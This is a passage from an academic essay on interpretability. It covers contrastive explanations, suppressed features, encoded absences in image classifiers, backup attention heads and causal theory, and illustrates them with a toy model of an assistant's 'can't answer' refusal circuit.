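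A larger problem is that several features may inhibit the same target. Suppose two units each contribute −3 to D on the familiar-name prompt. The total input is then −4, and removing either unit raises it only to −1, so D stays silent unless both are removed. This could easily happen in Claude, where groups of known-entity and known-answer features inhibit the "can't answer" features. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat assistant's persona, found in a preliminary check that ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it, partly because the model had the same information at several tokens and could recover at one what the ablation removed at another.

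Testing pairs of features would help, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A hundred active features at one token form 4,950 pairs, and 2,000 active features across a 20-token prompt form about 2 million.

The result also depends on the kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests circuits as explanations, calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats its main experiments with averages. If nine out of ten names are familiar, the average of K is 0.9. Replacing K with this value gives D an input of 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, so D stays silent and the search misses it. If half the names are familiar, the average is 0.5, D's input is 0.5, and the search finds D.

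A third possible rule is **usual activity**, which selects features that are normally active but silent on this prompt. It can miss features that are on "by default", even though it seems suited to them, because "default" here means what happens when nothing intervenes, and that may be rare. If most chat questions concern familiar names, D is usually silent, so the rule would not select it. Counting only questions about unfamiliar names would fix this, but the researcher would again be comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones. The rule would also select common features that are silent for irrelevant reasons, such as one that is active at the start of most long replies.

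A feature's usual activity also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a Llama model refused 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, while a Qwen model refused 1.7%. A feature responsible for refusals would usually be active on those questions in the Llama model and almost never in the Qwen model.

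A fourth rule selects silent features by their **trained function**. One version selects silences that are failures to perform that function. Developers train chat models to admit ignorance, so this version would select the silence of the "can't answer" features on the Karpathy question. Like the norm-based accounts of omissions, it would exclude their silence on the Jordan question. Another version selects every silent feature whose function is to produce the foil. On the Jordan prompt, it includes D but also X, since both produce apologies.

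A feature's function can also be unclear. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with tools trained on the base model, before any training to refuse, and suggest that later training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, the function of the unknown-entity feature might be to detect unfamiliar entities, to produce refusals, or both. Researchers usually infer a feature's function from texts in which it is active, and they can be wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

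### Replications and newer models

Several groups have rebuilt the tools. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, released a free library for making attribution graphs and running interventions, which they tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a joint account of this work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from several organisations reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models and often for less interesting behaviours. They describe graphs for state capitals, ambiguous sentences, spelling and date comparisons. No published work appears to replicate the whole default refusal circuit in another model.

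Parts of the circuit have better support. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for Ferrando and colleagues' features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single feature scored 0.814 at separating known from unknown entities, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations scored 0.887, though the difference was not statistically significant. The features therefore replicate as indicators of familiarity, but steering with them induced hallucinations rather than making the model's answers better match its knowledge.

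*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* provides evidence that a model's internal signs of ignorance differ from its tendency to refuse. A classifier used the Llama model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. On PopQA, the classifier beat predictions from the prompt's text by 24.94 percentage points, and by 20.76 points when the researchers left out refusals. Most of the signal therefore distinguished right from wrong answers on questions the model attempted. The activations contained information about likely mistakes, but this information did not lead to a refusal, much as Claude answered about Karpathy without having the fact.

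*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar structure in a different behaviour. Researchers injected a concept into a Gemma model by adding a direction to its activations. Certain "gate" features associated with answering "no" were active without an injection. Injecting a concept suppressed them, and the model's responses became more assertive. The researchers hypothesise that these features are linked to the model's reports about itself. If they are right, default denials that other features can suppress are not limited to questions about people.

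An automatic search for suppressed features in language models also appears to be missing from the published work. The closest experiment is on a model of gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced all of that model's features and found important ones that a selective search had missed. It also ablated features in pairs and in threes, and found substantial redundancy but no synergy, meaning that no combination had a larger effect than its members' separate effects would predict. A silent feature that activates only when two inhibitors are both removed would be an example of synergy. The lack of synergy in a gene model is weak evidence of how common such features are in a language model, where several features may represent the same familiar name.

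## Image classifiers that respond to what is missing

When the small network receives an unknown name in a chat, the "can't answer" unit D is active partly because there is no familiar name to suppress it. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues looked for units of this kind in image classifiers. For example, a classifier that has to tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel can use both the presence of a setter's snout and the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence for "Irish setter".

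They call this an encoded absence. A unit z encodes the absence of a concept c, in the context of an input x, if adding c to x lowers the unit's activation:

z(x with c) < z(x without c)

A concept here is any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way. It usually has a name, such as "dog snout", but it doesn't need one.

The simplest such unit has a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept, and a positive input, from a different concept or a constant, that keeps it active when the concept is missing. D has both, since a familiar name (K) contributes −3 and the chat format (H) contributes 2. In a chat, D therefore encodes the absence of a familiar name. Outside a chat, D's activation is 0 with or without a familiar name, so D meets the definition there only if one measures its total input, which a familiar name lowers from 0 to −3.

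### Making the missing concept visible

Standard attribution divides the credit for an output among what is in the input. A photograph of a setter contains no spaniel's snout, so no pixel can receive credit for the snout's absence. For the small network's apology for an unknown name, gradient × input gives H a credit of 4 and K a credit of −6 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result.

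Another common method, feature visualisation, searches for the inputs that activate a unit most. These inputs leave out whatever suppresses the unit. They may also be a poor guide to how the unit behaves in general. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect.

Hesse and colleagues make one change to each method:

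- **Non-target attribution** explains the score for a class on images of other classes. If a spaniel's snout lowers the score for "Irish setter", it should receive negative credit for that score on a picture of a spaniel.
- **Minimisation** searches for the inputs that lower a unit's total input most, instead of those that raise it most.

Both changes help with D. On the prompt with the familiar name, attributing D's total input gives H a credit of 2 and K a credit of −3. A familiar name outside the chat format minimises D's total input. However, gradient × input applied to the apology's logit still gives K zero credit on that prompt, so non-target attribution can miss a concept that has switched a unit off completely.

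In one test, the researchers trained a very small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from red and blue and a negative weight from green, as in the construction described above. On an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted only the pixels of other colours. On an image with a green pixel, the method gave that pixel negative credit for the same output. A method that swaps parts of two images also picked out the green pixel, but did not show whether the network relied on its presence or its absence. Because training did not always converge, the researchers ran it five times and reported the best run. The experiment shows that a network can learn to encode an absence, but it does not show how often this happens.

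Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that negative credit does not prove that a classifier encodes an absence, because attributions can be noisy. Their method also roughly doubled the computation for a classifier with two classes, and it needs more computation as the number of classes grows.

### Pasting patches into photographs

For a larger test, Hesse and colleagues used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the mean activation afterwards.

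| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The models' activations are on different scales, and the ViT figures use the lowest value anywhere in the image instead of the average. Within each model, the least activating patches lowered activation more than random patches did, for example by 2.04 compared with 0.30 in VGG19. The random patches are an important control because pasting anything into a photograph makes it unusual.

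The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. These counts are not very surprising, because the researchers searched the dataset for the patches that lowered each unit most, and almost any unit with negative weights will have some. Averaging across each photograph may also explain part of the drop in VGG19 and ResNet-50. Some averages fell below zero with larger patches, so the measurements must come from before the step that sets negative values to zero. A strongly negative value in one corner can therefore lower the average even if the unit responds to the rest of the photograph as before.

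A further experiment tested whether suppression affects the classification. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the unit that mattered most and pasted the eight patches that activate it least along the image's border. The label changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows a German shepherd also adds evidence for "German shepherd". When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the label changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This second result is better evidence that suppression affects the output, and it suggests that most of the 84% came from what the patches added. The test used only one unit per image, so it may underestimate the effect.

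The patches also give some idea of what the absences are for. In the researchers' examples, units that supported a class were often suppressed by features of similar classes. For instance, a unit important for "Border Collie" had lower activations for parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers hand-picked three of each unit's eight patches to make the pictures easier to interpret, and the full sets were more mixed.

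A unit can be active when a concept is absent without the absence causing the activity. In 2020, Mu and Andreas described units by logical formulas that could include NOT, based on where each unit was active in a set of images. When Hesse and colleagues inserted the concepts that these formulas negated, the mean activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 when they inserted random patches for the same units. The concepts therefore did not suppress the units, even though the units were inactive where those concepts appeared.

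### Inhibition with something to cancel

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) had already raised a problem with searching for the images that most inhibit a unit. Many classifiers set negative values to zero, so a total input of −3 has the same effect on later layers as one of −1. The most inhibiting images are also hard for people to interpret. In an experiment, 48 people each saw six images that strongly excited a unit, then tried to pick the most exciting and the most inhibiting image from nine others. They identified the exciting image well in all three layers tested, but were significantly worse at finding the inhibiting image in the two later layers than in the first.

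One proposal is to study maximally tense images, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. To find them, researchers add up the positive contributions to the unit from an earlier layer, add up the negative contributions separately, and select images for which both sums are large in magnitude.

| Prompt | Positive sum | Negative sum | Total input | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name, chat | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
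| Familiar name, chat | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Familiar name, no chat | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Minimisation selects the last prompt, where D would have been 0 even without the familiar name, rather than the chat, where the name makes a difference because D would otherwise have been 2. The patch experiment partly answers this objection because pasting an inhibiting patch into a strongly exciting photograph produces a tense image.

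A harder problem is that networks often represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so one can slightly excite unrelated units, and negative weights can cancel this interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent numbers. With 12 internal units, each output depended only on its own number. With fewer units, unrelated numbers also excited and inhibited each output. In the deeper layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, the same images tended to produce large positive and negative contributions for many different units, as expected if features overlap.

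A concept could therefore suppress a unit just because the network is cancelling interference, and still meet the definition of an encoded absence. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition from single units to directions in the activations, and argue that overlap would make a unit harder to describe but would not undermine their conclusions. Their argument is reasonable if the claim is that suppression occurs, but less convincing if the claim is that the network uses the missing concept as evidence.

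### A bias with two routes

In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to recognise the patch instead of the lesion. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) introduced a training penalty on a network's explanations, which taught a skin-cancer classifier to ignore such misleading features. Hesse and colleagues tested whether such a penalty is enough. They added artificial patches to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones, then trained three versions of a classifier: one with no penalty, one with a penalty on the patch's contribution to the "benign" logit, and one with a penalty on its contribution to both logits. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over five runs.

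| Correction | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A patch can favour "benign" by raising that logit or by lowering the logit for "malignant". If it adds *a* to the first and subtracts *b* from the second, the difference between them grows by *a* + *b*. A penalty on the "benign" logit reduces *a* but does not change *b*, so the absence of a patch still favours "malignant". Contrastive attribution would capture both contributions.

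The improvement from 0.41 to 0.59 is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. The researchers consider the bias removed because accuracy without patches matched the 0.81 of a classifier trained on unbiased images. But 0.59 is not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the corrected classifier still misclassified 57% of malignant lesions that had a patch. The researchers do not report how the classifier trained without bias did on those images. When they repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, correcting for absence as well raised accuracy on the inverted images only from 0.56 to 0.60.

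### From suppression to an explanation

Whether a unit encodes a concept's absence depends on how the unit would respond if the concept were present. Researchers can test this only approximately by adding the concept to a photograph, because anything they add covers something else. Even if the unit responds as expected, this does not show that the concept's absence explains why the classifier gave a particular photograph its label. A picture of an Irish setter lacks spaniels, Leonbergers and monkeys, and adding any of them might lower some unit that supports "Irish setter". Asking "Why 'Irish setter' rather than 'Sussex spaniel'?" narrows the candidates to things that a picture of a spaniel would have contained. Researchers would still have to check that adding the spaniel's snout changes the label to "Sussex spaniel", which the border-patch test does not establish because it counted a change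 to any label.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a contrast into their method in *Explanations based on the Missing*. They borrowed the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means a missing symptom that helps settle a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills suggests flu. For a neural network, a pertinent negative is a minimal addition to the input that would change its classification. For example, a handwritten 3 would be classified as a 5 if it had a short horizontal line at the top, so the line's absence is part of why the network classified it as a 3.

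To find the addition δ, the method minimises

c × max(s₀ − s₁, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where s₀ is the score of the original class after the addition and s₁ is the highest score of any other class. The first term favours additions that change the label, with κ setting how large a lead the new label should have. The other two favour small additions that affect few pixels, and c and β set the balance. An optional fourth term keeps the result close to realistic images.

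The method, not the person asking, chooses the foil, and it picks whichever class takes the smallest change to reach. In a test on invoices a network had classified by risk, one medium-risk invoice could have become either low-risk or high-risk. The method explained why it was not high-risk, because that took the smaller change. Experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives for a sample of 45 invoices, but someone who wanted to know why the medium-risk invoice was not low-risk would have needed a different answer.

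*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that produces a different output. A pertinent negative therefore concerns one classification, whereas an encoded absence concerns a unit. When the small network outputs an apology for an unknown name, the pertinent negative is the missing familiarity, because setting K to 1 changes the apology to a guess. The missing fact is not a pertinent negative, because the output is still an apology when F is set to 1. When the network outputs "basketball", all three inputs are already 1, so the answer has no pertinent negative in the input, even though it depends on D being inactive.

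Both methods also need a rule for what counts as adding something. Dhurandhar and colleagues treated black pixels as absent, which works for white digits on a black background, but black can be part of an object in a colour photograph. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019), Luss, Chen and colleagues therefore defined additions in terms of concepts, such as make-up on a face or the roundness of a skin lesion. In one example, they explained that a classifier labelled a lesion a melanoma because it was not rounder, since a rounder one would have been labelled a nevus, or mole. They could instead have said that the lesion was irregular, which sounds like something present. For measures like roundness, whether an explanation cites an absence therefore depends partly on which direction they chose to count as adding the concept.

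## Backup causes and conditions held fixed

A researcher can choose the right foil and a realistic replacement value and still find that a unit has no effect, because something else would have produced the same result without it. In what philosophers call overdetermination, two causes are each enough for an effect and both operate. Hitchcock gives the example of two people who put identical lethal doses of poison in the same cup of coffee at the same time. In preemption, one cause operates and keeps the other from doing so. For example, an assassin poisons the coffee, so a backup assassin who was ready to do it does nothing. In both examples, the victim would still have died if any one poisoner had held back, so the counterfactual test does not count that poisoner's act as a cause.

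Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has this problem because it relies on the counterfactual test. Redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but a single layer of a network has many neurons acting at once, and some of them probably do similar things. As evidence, he notes that researchers can remove parts of a trained network without much loss of performance.

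### Two units that suppress the same apology

The small network has this problem when two units each contribute −3 to the "can't answer" unit D, as in the earlier discussion of silent features. Let K2 be the second suppressor, which is also 1 when the name is familiar:

D = max(0, 2H − 3K − 3K2)

The table shows what happens on the prompt with the familiar name and the fact when a researcher removes one or both suppressors.

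| Removed | Input to D | D | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0 | 0 | "basketball" |
| K | −1 | 0 | 0 | "basketball" |
| K2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | "basketball" |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | apology |

A researcher who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither suppressor contributes to D's inactivity. She would be wrong even though her contrast is correct. The apology is the right foil, and 0 is the value both units have when the name is unknown.

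Patching in the other direction finds both units. On the unknown-name prompt, K and K2 are 0 and D is 2. Patching a value of 1 into either suppressor lowers D to 0, so each is sufficient to silence D, though neither is necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this result. Breaking a behaviour by patching cannot find all the inputs to an OR gate, where any one input is enough, and restoring a behaviour cannot find all the inputs to an AND gate, where every input is needed.

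Mueller recommends using both directions for this reason. He also suggests activating inactive units to see whether the behaviour appears. This would find more causes but also more false ones, such as the harmful-request unit X on a harmless prompt.

It is uncertain how often exact redundancy occurs. According to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. He thinks the effects of similar components usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. The effects of the two suppressors do add up, since each changes D's input by 3. Their separate effects on D's activation disappear only because it cannot go below zero. A researcher who already suspected D could therefore detect both suppressors by measuring its input instead of its activation.

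### Chains of dependence and altered circumstances

David Lewis dealt with preemption by defining causation as a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The effect need not depend directly on the cause. The victim's death does not depend on the assassin's act, but it does depend on the poison being in the coffee a moment later, which depends on that act. If the poison had vanished at that moment, the backup would still have done nothing, and the victim would have lived.

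The same reasoning works for a backup suppressor. Suppose K2 becomes active only if K fails on a familiar name, so it is normally 0. Setting K to 0 then activates K2, which keeps D silent. But K normally sends a signal of −3 to D. If that signal alone disappeared, K would still be 1, K2 would still be 0, and D would rise to 2. K is therefore a cause of D's silence through that signal. Chains do not help when K and K2 are both active, because K2 would silence D even if K's signal disappeared. Lewis said he had no clear intuitions about such cases.

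Another problem is that dependence is not always transitive. The enemy pilot's alarm clock in Hall's story is one example, and Mueller argues that the same is true of networks. It would be true of the small network if the chat format activated K2. For an unknown name in a chat, D's silence would depend on K2, and K2 would depend on the chat format. But D would also be silent outside a chat, so its silence would not depend on the chat format.

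Mueller reports Halpern's result that dependence carries along a chain if the first variable can produce every value of the middle one and every path to the last variable goes through the middle one. In a chat, the original small network meets both conditions for K, D and the apology's logit. Mueller doubts that real networks often meet them, because many units feed into each unit and many paths lead around it. He recommends reading each arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim about only the two units it connects.

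Mueller also warns against keeping only the units that change the output. One published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, contained a succession feature with no other features leading to it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

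Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl test for dependence under altered circumstances. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a version that Halpern published in 2015. In this version, a set of variables is a cause if changing them would prevent the outcome while certain other variables stay at their actual values, and if no smaller set would do. With the backup suppressor, setting K to 0 while holding K2 at its actual value of 0 raises D to 2, so K is a cause. When both suppressors are active, setting K to 0 while holding K2 at 1 does not activate D, so K by itself is not a cause. The pair is a cause, because changing both activates D and changing only one does not.

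Earlier versions of the definition also allow variables to be held at values they did not actually have. If K2 is set to 0, D depends on K, so each suppressor counts as a cause. A related approach, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) attributes to Beckers, defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each suppressor also meets this definition, since either is enough to silence D.

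However, allowing non-actual values makes too many things count as causes. Hitchcock discusses a counterexample from Hiddleston, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. If someone had poisoned it, the drinker's survival would have depended on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. By the same reasoning, a familiar name outside a chat counts as a cause of D's silence, although nothing was activating D.

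Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, measure how strong a cause is by considering all the alternative states together instead of choosing one altered circumstance. One step averages over every state of the other variables, with equal weight for each. In a chat, D is silent in three of the four combinations of K and K2, including both combinations where K is 1. The chance of silence therefore rises from 75% to 100% when K is 1, and the same is true of K2. The method assigns some causal strength to both suppressors, but the amount depends on giving rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

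### Whether language models have backups

The best-known backups in language models are attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, three heads in GPT-2 Small help write the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

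Gong and colleagues also removed the three main heads while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups had helped preserve the answer. Holding the backups fixed is the same operation as holding K2 at 0 in the Halpern-Pearl test.

Mueller cites backup heads as examples of preemption and says that simple ablation would reveal the main cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, as these heads are. If the backup were perfect, ablating the main cause would not change the output, and a researcher would miss both causes.

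Other research suggests that compensation is common but irregular. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased, even though a model never undergoes such damage in normal use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. Part of it came from a step near the output that rescales the activations, and part from small groups of neurons.

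Gong and colleagues find backups by comparing the effect of ablating each head before and after they remove the main heads. This comparison scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

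The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the method's ranking of heads correlated positively with how much each head contributed to the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.123. The method also needs a known set of main components to remove. In the small network, removing components one at a time would reveal neither of the two active suppressors, so the method could not start from them.

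Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then changed the activations of these core neurons by degrees. A dose λ of 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway to the value for the opposite answer, and −1 is that opposite value. For many other units, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

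E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a unit has an "own" term of 1 and a γ of −1.5. It lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.5 in the normal run, raises it by 1 when the core is neutral, and raises it by 2.5 when the core is reversed. An ablation would make it look as if the unit had begun to compensate, although its response to the core never changed. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative γ counterweights.

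Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

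These results are evidence against a sharp switch, at least in the units tested. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, and the response levelled off when they pushed the core past −1. Apart from the test on GPT-2 Small, they studied one task at one token, using units they chose because the weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity.

The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests. A head whose contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when others fail could also have a negative slope, since a counterweight need not oppose the answer in the normal run. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' contributions grew as they removed more of the main heads, as expected with a negative slope. The accounts still differ on whether a backup is ever completely idle. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly idle backup can look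 exactly like an irrelevant unit until the main cause fails. A counterweight already responds to the core, so small changes to the core could reveal it without ablation.

Both papers are recent preprints. Neither provides the clear case of overdetermination that Mueller found missing, because they concern components that respond when others change, whereas K and K2 each stay at 1 even when the other changes.

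### What frozen attention leaves out

A method can also miss a cause by holding constant something through which the cause acts. An attention head scores the tokens it can read from, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. When Ameisen and colleagues make an attribution graph, they freeze these weights at their values on the prompt. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so they can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. But the graph then shows what information the heads moved without showing why they took it from one token rather than another.

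Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the attention heads attended to it. Research on simpler models had found that certain heads attend to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", the same word the model has just read. Ameisen and colleagues concede that attribution graphs are a step backwards in this respect.

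The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the "B" in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

Freezing attention removes alternatives from the contrast class. The graph can show what would follow if the "Sally" features were weaker, but the heads attend to the same tokens in every alternative it covers. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Sally", with a score of 3, and "sad", with a score of 1. "Sally" gets 88% of the weight. If 2 of its 3 points come from "Sally" following "Aunt", then without the first "Aunt" the two words would get 50% each. With frozen attention, the weight on "Sally" stays at 88%, so the graph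 doesn't credit the first "Aunt" with directing attention to "Sally" rather than to "sad".

Holding K2 at 0 revealed a cause because K2 was on a side path, and fixing it isolated the direct path from K to D. The attention weights, however, are on the path from the first "Aunt" to the answer, so freezing them blocks that path and hides a cause.

### Tracing attention itself

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain attention scores. A head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the activations at both, so they break it down into pairs of features:

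score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the attending token, bⱼ is the activation of a feature at the token it may attend to, and wᵢⱼ is the head's fixed weight for that pair. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, to find which heads' scores need explaining.

This recovers much of the missing explanation for "Sally". One set of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads at the second "Aunt" then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the scores of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

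They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. Freezing the attention of all the other heads cut that number by more than half. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, so backups can complicate tests of attention as well.

For the multiple-choice question, the method found heads that tend to attend to features for correct answers, especially when the context requires choosing between options. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. The method did not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the relevant inputs.

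Attention also explained an answer that the features alone did not. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases, the graph led back to fairly generic features on the word "banana", which did not clearly explain why the answers differed. The information came through different attention heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

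A token's score still does not explain why a head attended to that token *rather than another*, because tokens compete for attention. The ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a researcher can subtract one score from the other, as with logits. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every token, including the negative contributions, but must look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. The number of feature pairs is another difficulty, since a hundred active features at each of two tokens form 10,000 pairs.

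Later research tries to make the scores easier to analyse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in the retrained model's graphs took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original's. But the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead divides each attention score into contributions from pairs of weight components, which researchers can add up or examine separately. *DifFRACT*, the method for image-generating models, still treats attention as constant and leaves its causes to future work.

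## Whether a mechanism relative to a contrast is still objective

In the small network, the retrieved fact (F) explains why the answer was "basketball" rather than "tennis", while the familiar name (K) matters most to why it was "basketball" rather than an apology. Two researchers with different foils would therefore name different mechanisms for the same output. One might conclude that such explanations only report what the researcher was interested in, but that conclusion runs together three claims:

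- **Context picks the question.** A researcher's interests determine which foil and baseline she chooses.
- **Context picks the answer.** Even after she has chosen them, her interests help determine what caused the output.
- **No causal facts exist apart from a context.**

The dependence on foils and baselines supports only the claim that context determines which question is being asked. "How far away is Lyon?" has no answer without a starting point, and people choose starting points to suit their purposes. But the distance from Paris to Lyon is the same whoever asks. Likewise, on the prompt with the familiar name and the fact, raising the "can't answer" unit D from 0 to 2 changes the output from "basketball" to an apology, whatever the researcher hoped to learn.

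If two researchers agree on the prompt, the foil and the replacement value, the network's equations determine the same result for both, even if their interests differ, so context does not pick the answer. The researchers might still disagree about whether to call D's inactivity a cause, for example because they have different views of what is normal, but they would agree about what happens when D changes.

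Hitchcock comes closer to the claim that there are no causal facts apart from a context. He doubts that there is always an objective fact about whether two events stand in the causal relation. In one of his examples, Captain yells "Fire!" to Assistant, who shoots at Victim. Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. People have no clear intuition about whether the yell was a cause of his survival. The yell made no difference compared with giving no order, because Victim would have survived anyway, but it saved him compared with giving the order silently. Both comparisons have definite results, even if there is no definite answer to whether the yell was a cause of his survival.

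### Contextualists and invariantists

Schaffer's contextualism is partly a theory of what causal sentences mean. The sentence "c caused e" expresses different claims in different conversations, because each conversation supplies its own alternatives to c and e. *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo 2015) argues that such a sentence has the same truth value in every conversation. Montminy and Russo agree that causes make a difference, but they think the circumstances of the events fix the relevant alternatives. On their account, c is a cause of e if at least one relevant change to c would have led to something significantly different from e. Removing c always counts as a relevant change.

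They object that some arguments for contextualism change the circumstances instead of the conversation. Northcott, for instance, told two versions of the story about the assassins. In one, a crowd was already carrying Victim out of range, so he would have escaped without the yell. In the other, Captain had been about to give a silent signal. The yell seems to cause Victim's survival only in the second version, but the versions differ in what would have happened, not in who is discussing it.

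When people cite different causes in the same circumstances, Montminy and Russo explain the difference by what is worth saying. Forest rangers investigating a fire would not mention oxygen, but a visitor from an oxygen-free planet might. The rangers already know that fires need oxygen, so mentioning it would be pointless, but not false. Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. "In the UK, driving on the right *at noon* is illegal" is true, but it sounds wrong because it suggests that driving on the right is legal at other times.

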